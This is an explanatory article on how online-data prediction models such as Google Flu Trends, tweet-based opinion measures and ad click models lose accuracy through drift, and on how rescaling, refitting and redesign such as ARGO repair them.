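# Why Models That Predict Human Behaviour from Online Data Lose Accuracy, and How Recalibration Works

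## What these systems predict and how they go out of date

A socio-technical prediction system is a model that predicts what people do or experience from the data they generate on a technical platform, such as a search engine, social network or advertising service. The outcome may happen on the platform, like a click, or away from it, like an illness, a change of opinion or the loss of a job. Researchers and companies fit the model to how people used the platform during one period, and its accuracy often falls over time. Recalibration is the general term for correcting the model against new measurements of the outcome.

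Flu is the standard example. People with a fever or a cough often search for their symptoms, so the share of searches about flu tends to rise and fall with the illness. Search counts are ready within about a day, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes a week or two to publish the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms. A model can therefore use searches to estimate the current share of visits before the official figure is out, which is called nowcasting. Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, was the best-known attempt.

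Posts can stand in for opinion polls in a similar way. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, collected a billion Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009 and picked out those that contained a topic word such as "jobs". For each day, they divided the number of these messages with a positive word by the number with a negative word. Averaged over 15 days, the ratio correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's daily poll of economic confidence. This is a decent match for such a crude method, which is also much cheaper than a telephone poll.

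Online advertising models predict clicks. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model design that Meta now uses in its major ad models. The model takes a user, an item, the sequence of items the user interacted with before, and context such as demographics, and outputs the probability that the user will click. Some of these inputs are very recent. *X-split Argus* (2026), for example, presents an ad-ranking system that combines a compressed summary of a user's long history with that user's most recent events. But the parameters date from the last training run, so a model can still interpret recent events using patterns learned from older data.

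The fitting works in much the same way in all these cases. Analysts take a stretch of history for which they have both the inputs and the ground truth, meaning the trusted measurement against which they check predictions: doctor visits, poll results, recorded clicks. They then choose the parameters that bring the model's output closest to it. For O’Connor and colleagues the model was a straight line,

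y_t = b + a(x_t + x_{t−1} + … + x_{t−k+1}) + ε_t,

where y_t is the poll result on day t, the x's are the sentiment ratios of the last k days, and ε_t is noise. Fitting means finding a and b. Afterwards the analysts hold those numbers fixed and put in new x's, at a time or place where ground truth is late or missing. The whole procedure depends on the old relation between x and y still holding.

The physicist Vespignani (2009), in *Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems*, gave an early explanation of why models that predict human behaviour might lose accuracy. He was discussing a wider class of systems, including transport networks, power grids and the spread of epidemics through air travel. He pointed out that weather forecasters can start from the physical laws of fluids and gases, while forecasters of social systems start from a limited knowledge of human behaviour. He thought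 steady-state data might support forecasts under "normal" conditions, but in a pandemic or natural disaster people behave in ways those data do not cover. People also react to predictions they hear about.

### Three sources of drift

Drift is any change over time in the data or in their relation to the outcome. It can happen without a disaster, and it may or may not harm accuracy. The sociologist Matthew Salganik sorts drift by its source in "Drifting", a section of *Bit by Bit*, his textbook on social research in the digital age.

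Population drift is a change in who uses the platform. The average age of social media users has risen since 2008, but the mix of users can also change quickly. During the 2012 US presidential election, the proportion of political tweets written by women fluctuated from day to day. If a model estimates public mood from posts, a change in who is posting could look like a change in mood. Twitter's message volume grew 50-fold over the two years of data that O'Connor and colleagues studied, and they thought that its users' demographics and habits had probably changed too.

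Behavioural drift is a change in how people use the platform. Salganik's example comes from the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey, which Tufekci (2014), in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, followed both on Twitter and on the ground. Use of twenty protest hashtags rose sharply on 30 May and had dropped off by 3 June. The protests continued and even intensified, and many people's feeds contained almost nothing else. An analyst with only the hashtag counts would conclude that the protests had died down, or at least that people had stopped discussing them. Protesters told Tufekci that once everyone knew the topic, they no longer needed a hashtag to draw attention to it, and including one used up scarce characters.

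System drift is a change in the platform itself. Facebook has raised the limit on the length of status updates over time, so researchers studying updates over a long period may mistake the effect of a higher limit for a change in users. The sources of drift can also mix, because a platform's design can contribute to changes in behaviour. Twitter's 140-character limit, for example, was part of the reason protesters changed their behaviour.

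Salganik quotes a rule from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". Platform companies have no reason to follow this rule, because they change their products to serve users and advertisers, not to keep their data useful for measurement.

### The same changes in notation

Salganik's categories describe causes. Statisticians usually describe the result instead. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. Then P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the input, which is what a predictive model estimates. Three kinds of change matter most:

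- Covariate shift: P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector whose training pictures all came from sunny days. In snow the pictures look different, but a car is still a car.
- Label shift: P(y) changes while P(x | y), the inputs typical of each outcome, stays the same. In an example from *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023), pneumonia surges when the flu season starts, while the way pneumonia produces symptoms is rather stable.
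- Concept drift: P(y | x) changes, so the same input now means something else. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, mention a change in tax law, after which different attributes mark a taxpayer as compliant.

Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Both Webb et al. and Barboza et al. use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), which covers everything on the list. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists the names that different researchers give to a change in P(y | x). One of them is "population drift", which Salganik uses to mean something else.

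The categories also overlap. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, 10 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy search for "fever" in a given week. If 2 percent of the city is sick, the searchers are 200 sick people and 980 healthy ones, so a searcher has a 17 percent chance of being sick. If 10 percent is sick, the searchers are 1,000 sick people and 900 healthy ones, and the chance is 53 percent. The change in P(y) changed P(y | x), even though sick and healthy people searched at the same rates as before. *ELSA* (2023) makes the same point about infections and symptoms. Label shift is still a useful category because it can be corrected with one number, the new P(y).

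### A small example: the doubled search

In a simplified version of the city, only ill people search for the symptom, and one in ten of them does so. In a week with 2,000 ill people, there are 200 searches. Analysts compare searches with the doctors' counts over many weeks and arrive at the rule "number ill = 10 × searches", which works perfectly.

Then the search engine starts suggesting the full query when someone types the first letters of the symptom, and two sick people in ten now search for it. The number of ill people stays at 2,000, but searches rise to 400 and the unchanged model estimates 4,000.

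If each week is one case, P(y) is the same as before because illness has not changed. P(x) is different because a week with a given amount of illness now brings twice as many searches. P(y | x) is also different, since 400 searches used to mean 4,000 ill people and now mean 2,000. One change to the platform (system drift) therefore altered how people search (behavioural drift), which appears in the statistics as both a change in the inputs and concept drift. If the suggestion also attracted new users to the search engine, that would add population drift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines concept shift, where the outcome causes the inputs, as a change in P(x | y) while P(y) stays the same. This definition closely fits the example, because illness causes searches.

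Barboza and colleagues explain why these changes occur together. They describe the world as a structural causal model, a set of functions that each compute one variable from its direct causes and some noise. Drift is then a change in a function, in the noise, or in which variables cause which. A change in one place alters the distributions of the variables downstream, so several distributions can shift at once. The search suggestion changes the function that computes searches from illness, but not what causes illness.

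They also warn that drifts with different causes can look alike in the data but require different responses. In the city example, suppose a real epidemic, rather than the new suggestion, had doubled the number of sick people to 4,000. Searches would again be 400, and the model's estimate of 4,000 would be correct. Nobody could tell the epidemic from the new suggestion using search counts alone. They would need ground truth, or at least knowledge that the search engine had changed.

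Population drift can also change the link between two variables when the effect of one on the other stays the same. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to severe cases, who are also less likely to recover. If the proportion of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works exactly as before. Age could have a similar effect on a social network. It plausibly affects both the words people use and how they feel about the economy, so the link between words and opinion could weaken as the user base ages, even if no individual user's vocabulary or opinions changed.

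### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Drift also differs in pace. Abrupt drift replaces the old pattern very quickly; Webb and colleagues give a stock market crash as an example. Gradual drift happens in small steps, as when a platform's users grow older. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns. For example, a person may use a phone app differently at home and at work. O'Connor and colleagues found that all their topic words were more frequent on weekdays than at weekends.

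Webb and colleagues found the informal definitions of "gradual" too loose to say which cases counted, and they wrote formal ones. One of their categories, probabilistic drift, suits platforms well, because companies often release a feature to a growing share of users. During the release the data are a mixture,

P_t = (1 − f_t) P_old + f_t P_new,

where f_t rises from 0 to 1. In the example city, when half of the users have the new suggestion, 15 sick people in 100 search, and the model estimates 3,000 ill instead of 2,000. An analyst who watched only the estimates would see what looks like a growing outbreak.

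Some changes are very brief. Webb and colleagues call this blip drift and give the example of the Cyber Monday sales, when one day of online shopping looks unlike most of the year. A model that adapts to a blip may lose accuracy if it does not return to its earlier state the next day. The pace of change therefore affects how much recent data to use for an update and how often to update the model.

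### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies or levels. If an ad model is well calibrated, about 2 in 100 of the cases it gives a 2 percent chance of a click end in a click. Ranking ability is the ability to put likelier cases above less likely ones. Doubling every prediction makes a calibrated model poorly calibrated but doesn't change its ranking. In the doubled-search example, the model's estimates are too high after the change, but a week with 3,000 ill people still receives a higher estimate (6,000) than a week with 2,000 (4,000).

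Some common checks therefore miss this fault. Multiplying all the estimates by the same number doesn't change their correlation with doctor visits, so within the new weeks the two would still correlate perfectly. The estimates can rank weeks in the wrong order only when a week from before the change is compared with one from after it. For example, a new week with 2,000 ill people and an estimate of 4,000 would rank above an old week with 3,000 ill people and an estimate of 3,000.

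Hou and colleagues evaluate Meta's ad models with normalised entropy, partly because bad calibration raises the score, and lower is better. It divides the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) by the background entropy, which is roughly the error from predicting the average click rate for every case. A more common measure, AUC, is the chance that a model scores a random click above a random non-click, so it depends only on how the model ranks cases. If an advertiser pays per click, the expected revenue from showing an ad is the price per click times the click probability, so predicting twice the true probability makes the ad look twice as valuable as it is.

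### Three depths of recalibration

Rescaling is the smallest repair, because it adjusts the model's output without changing the model. In the example city, every estimate is twice what it should be, so halving them all fixes the problem completely. But the analysts have to learn that factor from the doctors' counts, so the estimates stay wrong until the first counts after the change come in.

Rescaling can also deal with label shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that the correction typically involves reweighting or calibrating the class priors, that is, the assumed P(y). In terms of odds, the rule is

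new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds).

In the city where healthy people search too, the odds that a searcher was ill were 200 to 980 when 2 percent of people were ill. When 10 percent are ill, the prior odds rise from 2:98 to 10:90, a factor of about 5.4. Multiplying the searcher's odds by that factor gives about 1.11, or a probability of 53 percent, the same answer as counting the searchers again.

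Refitting, which machine-learning papers call retraining, goes further and estimates the parameters again on recent data, with the same inputs. It becomes necessary when a change affects some inputs more than others. Suppose that one in ten young sick people types query A and one in ten older sick people types query B. The model estimates the number of sick people as 10A + 10B, where A and B are the numbers of searches. Then a new search suggestion doubles the use of A only. A week with 1,500 young and 500 older sick people gives an estimate of 3,500, and a week with 500 young and 1,500 older sick people gives 2,500. The true number is 2,000 in both weeks, so no single multiplier can correct both estimates. Refitting changes the formula to 5A + 10B, which gives the right number in both weeks.

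Refitting is therefore the usual answer to concept drift, so long as the inputs still carry information about the outcome. Covariate shift, a change in P(x), does no damage if the fitted rule is right over the whole range of inputs. But a model that learned mostly from young users may have been inaccurate for older users all along, and those errors lower its overall accuracy once older users become numerous. Webb and colleagues recount that one group held that changes in P(y | x) matter most because they force an update, while a later author argued that changes in P(x) matter too because they can make accuracy on particular cases more important.

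A single multiplier can be re-estimated from a handful of ground-truth observations, but a model with many weights needs far more, and platform data do not supply them. O'Connor and colleagues had millions of messages per day but only a few hundred poll readings for each question. The choice of repair also depends on the size of the change. Webb and colleagues suggest keeping the old model after a small abrupt drift and refining it as evidence arrives. After a large one, it may be best to abandon the model and start again.

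Redesign means changing the inputs, the labels or the target when refitting is no longer enough. The Gezi protest hashtags are a clear case where new inputs are needed, because once people discuss a protest without its hashtag, changing the weight on the hashtag count can't recover how much they discuss it. Tufekci proposed using the hashtag only to find a sample of users, then collecting everything those users post.

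Sometimes the outcome needs a new definition. Doctors who once labelled certain cloudy patterns in chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, label them as COVID-19 pneumonia, and a model without that category cannot predict it, even after refitting. A simpler version of this problem arises in click models whenever a web page gains a new option. Webb and colleagues treat this as the appearance of a new class, whose probability was zero throughout the old data. Those data therefore contain no examples of anyone choosing the new option.

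## Google Flu Trends and the flu forecasts refitted every week

Google Flu Trends published estimates from November 2008 to August 2015, so anyone can compare them with the CDC's figures week by week.

### The original model and the 2009 pandemic

Google's engineers started with weekly counts for the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like growth in illness. Then they compared the queries with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept about 45 that matched best.

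Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, an evaluation by staff of Google and the CDC, describe the last step as a straight line on the log-odds scale. If Q_t is the share of all searches in week t that used one of the chosen queries, and P_t is the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness, then

ln(P_t / (1 − P_t)) = b + a ln(Q_t / (1 − Q_t)) + ε_t.

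The model did not weight the queries individually, so each counted in proportion to how often people typed it. During a flu season, the model's only input was search data. Google later explained that it had used the CDC's figures only for the initial training.

With so many candidates and so few data points, some queries will match by chance. If one unrelated query in a million did, that would be 50 queries, more than the model used. Many other things also happen in flu season, so the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand.

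In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States. Cook and colleagues found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave (late March to early August). Over the whole pandemic the estimates were too low by 1.4 percentage points on average, more than five times the average error of the six previous seasons. The model put the autumn peak in the right week, but it missed the spring wave and underestimated the size of the outbreak.

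The choice of queries probably caused much of the problem. Searches about complications of flu, such as "pnumonia" (a common misspelling), made up 48 percent of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia than the amount of illness suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking doctor visits. Cook and colleagues could not determine why, but people may use different words when they fall ill in summer. The ground truth may have shifted too, because people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

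Google released a revised model on 24 September 2009. The engineers added data from the first months of the pandemic and replaced most of the queries, so this was a redesign as well as a refit. The new model had about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one, and searches about flu symptoms rose from 8 to 69 percent of the volume. The new model's correlation in the first wave was 0.95, but Google had fitted it to that wave. The second wave is a fairer test because most of it came after the release. In that wave, the new model's root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.7 percentage points, against 2.3 for the original.

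### A hundred weeks too high

Cook and colleagues wrote that Google would keep updating the model every year. But *Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 account by the engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues, says that the 2009 revision was the only one since the launch, because the model had done well in the following years. Google's 2014 post, however, says that the company retrained the model every year. The engineers' account is more detailed and fits better with what happened next.

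Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The overestimation became widely known in February 2013, when Butler reported in *Nature* that the model had drastically overestimated that winter's peak (*When Google got flu wrong*, 2013). In the worst week, which began on 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56 percent of doctor visits and the CDC's figure was 4.52 percent.

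The errors of the previous winter had been easier to overlook. Copeland and colleagues put the largest error before the 2012–13 season at 1.13 percentage points, in the first week of January 2012. Flu levels were low that week, so the error was large in relative terms. Google's estimate was 2.86 percent, which was 64 percent higher than the CDC's figure of 1.74 percent.

The engineers also explained that they cared mostly about when a season started and peaked, and that its magnitude was generally secondary. A team with those priorities can tolerate poor calibration for a long time. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, later compared Google's estimates with a naive forecast that repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week. In the 2012–13 season the two had almost the same correlation with the truth, about 0.93,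 but the RMSE of Google's estimates was more than four times as large. Google's estimates also missed the peak by about four weeks.

### News coverage, overfitting or a changed search engine

The size of the errors is a matter of public record, but their causes are not, and outsiders have had to infer them.

Copeland and colleagues at Google thought that heavy news coverage of a severe season had led worried people to search for flu. The system had "spike detectors" to remove sudden surges lasting three to seven days, but this surge lasted all season. The team had direct evidence that coverage could change search volumes. When the New York Times printed one of the model's queries in 2008, traffic on that query rose immediately. For 2012–13, they had only a chart of media volume alongside the model's error. Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, a history of the project, adds that reporters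 used Google's own record-high estimates in their stories, which may have prompted more searches.

In 2014 the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues, including Vespignani, made the strong objection that one winter's panic could not explain two years of overestimates. They also argued that the 2009 version had stayed accurate during earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This argument is less convincing because the 2009 version's training data covered the bird flu scare and the first months of the swine flu one, so Google had in effect picked queries that tracked flu well during those scares.

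Overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data, explains the failure of 2009 better than the later one. Lazer's group thought that the first version had partly learned to detect winter, which would not help it detect an outbreak in May. Yang and colleagues found the same problem when they entered the CDC's figures up to March 2009 into Google Correlate, a public tool that returned the queries most similar to a given series. The results included "march vacation", "basketball standings" and "virginia wrestling". These queries disappeared when they added data up to May 2010, which covered the off-season outbreak. A model that detects winter might well overestimate flu in a mild season like 2011–12, but it is harder to see why it would also do so through two summers and in the severe season of 2012–13.

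Lazer's group considered changes to the search engine a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". A person who searched for flu might then see a suggestion about flu treatments, and a person with a cough might go on to look up how flu differs from a cold. As with the doubled search in the example city, this could have raised the number of searches nationally without any rise in flu. Using Google Correlate, the group found that both kinds of search correlated closely with the model's errors. The new suggestions also appeared about two months before the long run of overestimates.

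The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, though. Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders could not tell whether the affected searches were in the model. Google's search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, any of which might have affected the estimates. People who had read alarming news could also have looked up treatments without any suggestion from Google.

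Some figures in the engineers' paper help to weigh these explanations, although Copeland and colleagues did not use them this way. They show what other models would have estimated in five weeks around the peak. These models included the live model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 and an elastic net, a regression that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weak ones. All figures are percentages of doctor visits, except those in the last row, which are calculated from the others and given in percentage points.

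| Week starting | CDC | Live model | Same model, retrained | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Dec 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| 30 Dec 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| 6 Jan 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| 13 Jan 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| 20 Jan 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |
| Mean absolute error | | 4.56 | 2.41 | 1.13 |

Retraining alone removed about half of the error. The cause of that half must already have been present in the older data, which fits a change to the search engine in 2011 or early 2012 better than a panic in January 2013. The other half came either from something new that winter, such as the news coverage, or from the model's crude design. The design probably caused a good part of it, since the elastic net removed half of the remaining error. These proportions are rough because they cover only five weeks and Google ran the alternatives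 after it knew the actual flu levels.

### Changes by the provider and manipulation by users

Lazer's group also distinguished two sources of change in online data, and the distinction applies well beyond flu. In "blue team" dynamics, a provider changes its service for its own business reasons. When Google recommends searches that other people have made, for example, those searches become more common, so its recommendations partly create the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. In "red team" dynamics, the people under observation try to manipulate the data. Political campaigns and companies know that journalists watch Twitter, and they have used many tactics to make their candidate or product trend there. Others have used social networks to spread rumours about share prices. The group saw no sign of manipulation in Google Flu Trends.

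Google did not redesign its search page in response to flu forecasts, so a refit could correct for the change once enough ground-truth data had arrived. Someone trying to manipulate the forecast may react to the refit, and has more reason to try as more people rely on the forecast. Keeping the queries secret offers some protection, and Copeland and colleagues defended Google's secrecy by arguing that publishing the list would skew the model. But secrecy also prevented anyone outside the company from checking whether a new search feature had affected the queries in use.

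### How much of the repair was recalibration?

The overestimates were not random. Last week's error predicted this week's, and the errors varied with the time of year. Lazer's group used these patterns to repair the estimates. In outline, their model was

estimate_t = seasonal term + a × (earlier CDC figures) + b × (Google's estimate_t) + c × (Google's earlier errors).

If Google's estimates had been too high in recent weeks, the last term lowered the new estimate. The group compared this combination with Google's estimates alone and with a model that used only the seasonal term and the earlier CDC figures. In weeks not used for fitting, the mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points for Google, 0.311 for the model with only CDC data, and 0.232 for the combination.

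The combination cut Google's error by 52 percent, while a model using only official data cut it by 36 percent, more than two thirds as much. The difference is not an exact measure of what recalibration contributed, because the combination uses official data in two ways. They are an input, since recent flu levels are a good guide to current ones, and they are also the ground truth for measuring Google's past errors. The three error figures do not separate these uses.

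Separating the effect of refitting from that of past flu figures requires a search model that is refitted regularly but does not use those figures as inputs. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) built one in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* by revising Google's system from outside the company. Their model selects queries automatically and updates itself every week as new CDC figures arrive. Yang and colleagues tested it on 2009–2015 and found that its RMSE was 0.92 times that of the naive forecast, which repeats last week's figure. The ratio for Google's estimates was 2.22. Some of this improvement must come from better query selection and from separate weights for the queries, so it is an upper limit on what refitting alone achieved.

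Google retrained the model with the original method for the 2013–14 season, then launched a new one for 2014–15 that learned continuously from CDC data. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the RMSE of the published estimates was 0.99 times the naive forecast's in 2013–14 and 0.70 times in 2014–15. Both ratios were much lower than the 4.45 of 2012–13, though seasons differ in difficulty. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, reviewed the 2013–14 season and concluded that the model still appeared to have problems.

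The new model ran for only one season. On 20 August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop running its own website and pass the search data to institutions that specialise in infectious disease. The company said the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*. Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* reports that Google researchers have since returned to the idea with AI methods.

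### Refitting on the last few weeks

Past flu figures do well by themselves, so Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, tested whether adding search data improves flu estimates. They compared two models that they refitted every week from 2010 to 2013. The baseline used only past CDC figures and was an ARIMA model, a standard type that predicts a series from its own recent values and recent errors. The second model added Google's flu estimate for the current week. Both used a moving window, meaning that each was fitted only to the most recent weeks of data.

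Adding Google's estimate cut the mean absolute error by 16.0 percent with a window of 32 weeks, 21.3 percent with 16 weeks and 52.7 percent with 4 weeks. Preis and Moat refitted both models equally often, so these reductions measure the benefit of search data rather than of refitting.

Adding Google's estimate improved the forecasts most with the 4-week window, where the two models were least accurate. It reduced the median error from 0.137 to 0.082, compared with a reduction from 0.095 to 0.067 with the 32-week window. Four weeks of data are probably too few to estimate how one week's flu relates to the next, which would weaken the baseline and leave more room for improvement. Of the four windows that Preis and Moat tried, the longest gave the lowest median error for the model with search data.

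Google's estimates helped even though they were too high for much of this period. A model that is refitted every week can reduce the weight it gives them.

### ARGO, step by step

Preis and Moat could adjust only the weight on Google's finished estimate. ARGO, which stands for AutoRegression with GOogle search data, has a separate weight for each search term. Yang and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

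1. Take the CDC's figures for the last 52 weeks and this week's search volumes for 100 terms from Google Correlate. A full year of figures lets the model use last winter as a guide to this one.
2. Convert the CDC's figures to log-odds (y) and the search volumes to logarithms (X), which makes both series better suited to a linear model.
3. Fit the equation y_t = μ + α_1 y_{t−1} + … + α_52 y_{t−52} + β_1 X_{1,t} + … + β_100 X_{100,t} + ε_t to the most recent 104 weeks.
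4. Put in this week's searches and the CDC's figures up to last week, and convert the result back to a percentage.
5. When the CDC's next figure arrives, add it to the data, drop the oldest week and fit everything again.

Step 3 has a problem, because there are 153 numbers to estimate and only 104 weeks of data. Ordinary least squares has no unique answer in this situation. ARGO therefore minimises

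(sum of squared errors) + λ (|α_1| + … + |α_52| + |β_1| + … + |β_100|).

The second part, an L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the weights and multiplies the total by λ, which sets the penalty's strength. If a term improves the fit by less than its weight adds to the penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero and the term drops out. λ is chosen by cross-validation, which tests the model on portions of the data held back from fitting. In an average week ARGO kept only 14 of the 100 search terms, and it usually gave zero weight to accidental matches such as "march vacation". Yang and colleagues also tried penalising the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without removing any. On data from 2007 to early 2009, before their main test began, this gave an RMSE 1.17 times that of the naive forecast, compared with 0.64 times for the L1 penalty.

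The equation is based on the idea that this week's flu level depends on the levels in earlier weeks, and this week's searches depend on this week's flu level. The link between flu and searches can change over time, so the model is fitted only to data from the last two years.

The weekly refit can also change how much the model relies on each source. When the H1N1 outbreak began in spring 2009, the figures from earlier years pulled ARGO's estimate too low. A week later, the refit had shifted some weight from past flu figures to searches, which corrected the estimate. In the 2012–13 season, an unprecedented surge in searches pushed the estimate too high, but ARGO missed the peak by only one week.

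Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on the period from March 2009 to July 2015. Every error below is a multiple of the error of the naive forecast, which repeats last week's figure, so a number above 1 means that the model did worse than the naive forecast. They refitted all the models except the naive forecast and Google Flu Trends on a two-year moving window.

| Model | Inputs | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
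|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | last week's CDC figure | 1 | 1 |
| Google Flu Trends | searches | 2.22 | 1.83 |
| Santillana and colleagues' model | searches | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Three-week autoregression | last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The same plus Google's estimate | both | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ARGO | both | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Neither searches alone nor three weeks of past flu figures alone did much better than the naive forecast, even with regular refitting. The large gain came from combining searches with a year of flu figures and giving each search term its own weight. The separate weights seem to matter a good deal. In 2012–13, adding Google's finished estimate to the three-week autoregression raised its RMSE from 1.19 to 1.28 times the naive forecast's, while ARGO's was 0.69 times. This resembles the earlier example of queries A and B, where no single multiplier could correct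 a change that affected only one of them.

Yang and colleagues did not include a version of ARGO with its weights frozen at an early date, so their comparison does not directly show how much the weekly refit contributes. The closest test is Google's comparison of its live model with the same model retrained, which covers only five weeks.

The CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them, so a test that uses the final figures, as many do, gives a model better data than it would have had at the time. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the figures as first available, and ARGO's errors hardly changed. Google Trends, the public source of search volumes, also revises its past data, and ARGO's results varied somewhat depending on the day the data were downloaded.

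### Later versions and simpler rivals

Several teams have since adapted ARGO to smaller areas and other countries. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) presents ARGO2, which covers the ten US health regions. It first estimates flu in each region from local searches, then adjusts that figure using the national estimate, recent changes in flu and the correlations between regions. *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021) presents ARGOX, which does something similar for states. *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* (Ning, Hussain and Wang, 2024) presents ARGO-C, which groups search terms whose volumes rise and fall together, such as "treat flu" and "how to treat the flu", and adds a penalty that can remove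 a whole group at once.

The table gives their mean absolute errors in percentage points. The regional and state figures are averages over the areas, and the periods differ.

| Area and period | Model | Error | Naive forecast | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation, 2009–2020 | ARGO | 0.158 | 0.210 | 25% |
| Nation, 2009–2020 | ARGO-C | 0.156 | 0.210 | 26% |
| Regions, 2009–2018 | ARGO2 | 0.224 | 0.268 | 16% |
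| States, 2014–2020 | ARGOX | 0.339 | 0.388 | 13% |

At the national level, grouping search terms improved very little on the 2015 model by this measure. ARGO-C's advantage was larger in RMSE (0.246 against 0.261), but the 2015 model had the lower mean absolute error in some seasons, including 2012–13 and 2017–18. The improvement over the naive forecast was smaller for smaller areas. Ning, Yang and Kou explain that fewer people search in a region than in the whole country, so many terms have a recorded volume of zero, and that the CDC's regional figures are noisier because they come from fewer patients.

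Most of the regional methods in the CDC's 2015–16 forecasting challenge did worse than the naive forecast, according to Ning, Yang and Kou. Models that use a full year of past flu figures do better than the naive forecast. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* (Lu, Hattab and colleagues, 2019) compared such a model with a version of ARGO that also used electronic health records. ARGO had the lower RMSE in 83 of 111 combinations of state and season, but the lower percentage error in only 47. This is probably because ARGO is more accurate than the other model when there is a lot of flu and less accurate when there is little. Lu and colleagues got better results by adding a model based on flu in other states and choosing each week between it and ARGO according to their recent performance.

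Results from Latin America were also mixed. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* (Clemente, Lu and Santillana, 2019) tested ARGO in eight countries against a model that used only a year of past flu figures. ARGO cut the error by 33 percent in Brazil and 24 percent in Mexico, but search data did not improve the estimates in Bolivia or Uruguay. Uruguay was missing many weeks of official data, which left less data to train the model. ARGO was late for 24 of 39 epidemic peaks, compared with 30 for the simpler model.

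Almost all of this evidence is retrospective. For each past week, the researchers gave the model only earlier data, but they designed the model after seeing how Google Flu Trends had failed, an advantage that a live forecaster does not have. The ARGO2 paper has the best safeguard in this group of studies, a method frozen in December 2016. In the 2017–18 season, which had played no part in the design, the method's mean absolute error was 34 percent below the naive forecast's.

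Even ARGO-C's main results stop in March 2020. COVID-19 causes many of the same symptoms as flu, so the CDC's count of flu-like illness began to include COVID patients. Refitting the model every week would only have made it track this mixed count more closely. Ning, Hussain and Wang ended their main analysis there because they suspected that neither the count nor their search terms still represented flu well. They suggest using new search terms or predicting a different target, such as hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu.

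## Long-run observation: platform signals that stopped tracking the world

Researchers have followed a few platform signals besides Google Flu Trends long enough to see their agreement with official figures weaken or disappear. Some of these declines look like drift, but at least one signal may never have worked.

### Tweets about jobs and consumer confidence

O'Connor and colleagues' comparison of tweets with opinion polls covered only 2008 and 2009. In those years, the sentiment of tweets containing the word "jobs" had a correlation of 0.64 with the Index of Consumer Sentiment, which the University of Michigan calculates from five questions in a monthly survey of about 500 people. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues followed this result until June 2014 in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*.

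Conrad and colleagues repeated the analysis with tweets from a different archive and got 0.65. The relationship stayed strong when they extended the data to 2011, but it disappeared when they added 2012 to 2014.

They first suspected that Twitter had changed, with advertisements and irrelevant messages perhaps crowding out tweets about the economy. To test this, they wrote an algorithm to sort the tweets into categories, and it matched their own classification for about 75 percent of a sample of 500. Only 8 percent of the tweets were about news or politics, while 28 percent were about someone's own job, 27 percent advertised vacancies, and 12 percent were irrelevant, including many about Steve Jobs. The rest were mostly links to articles and lists.

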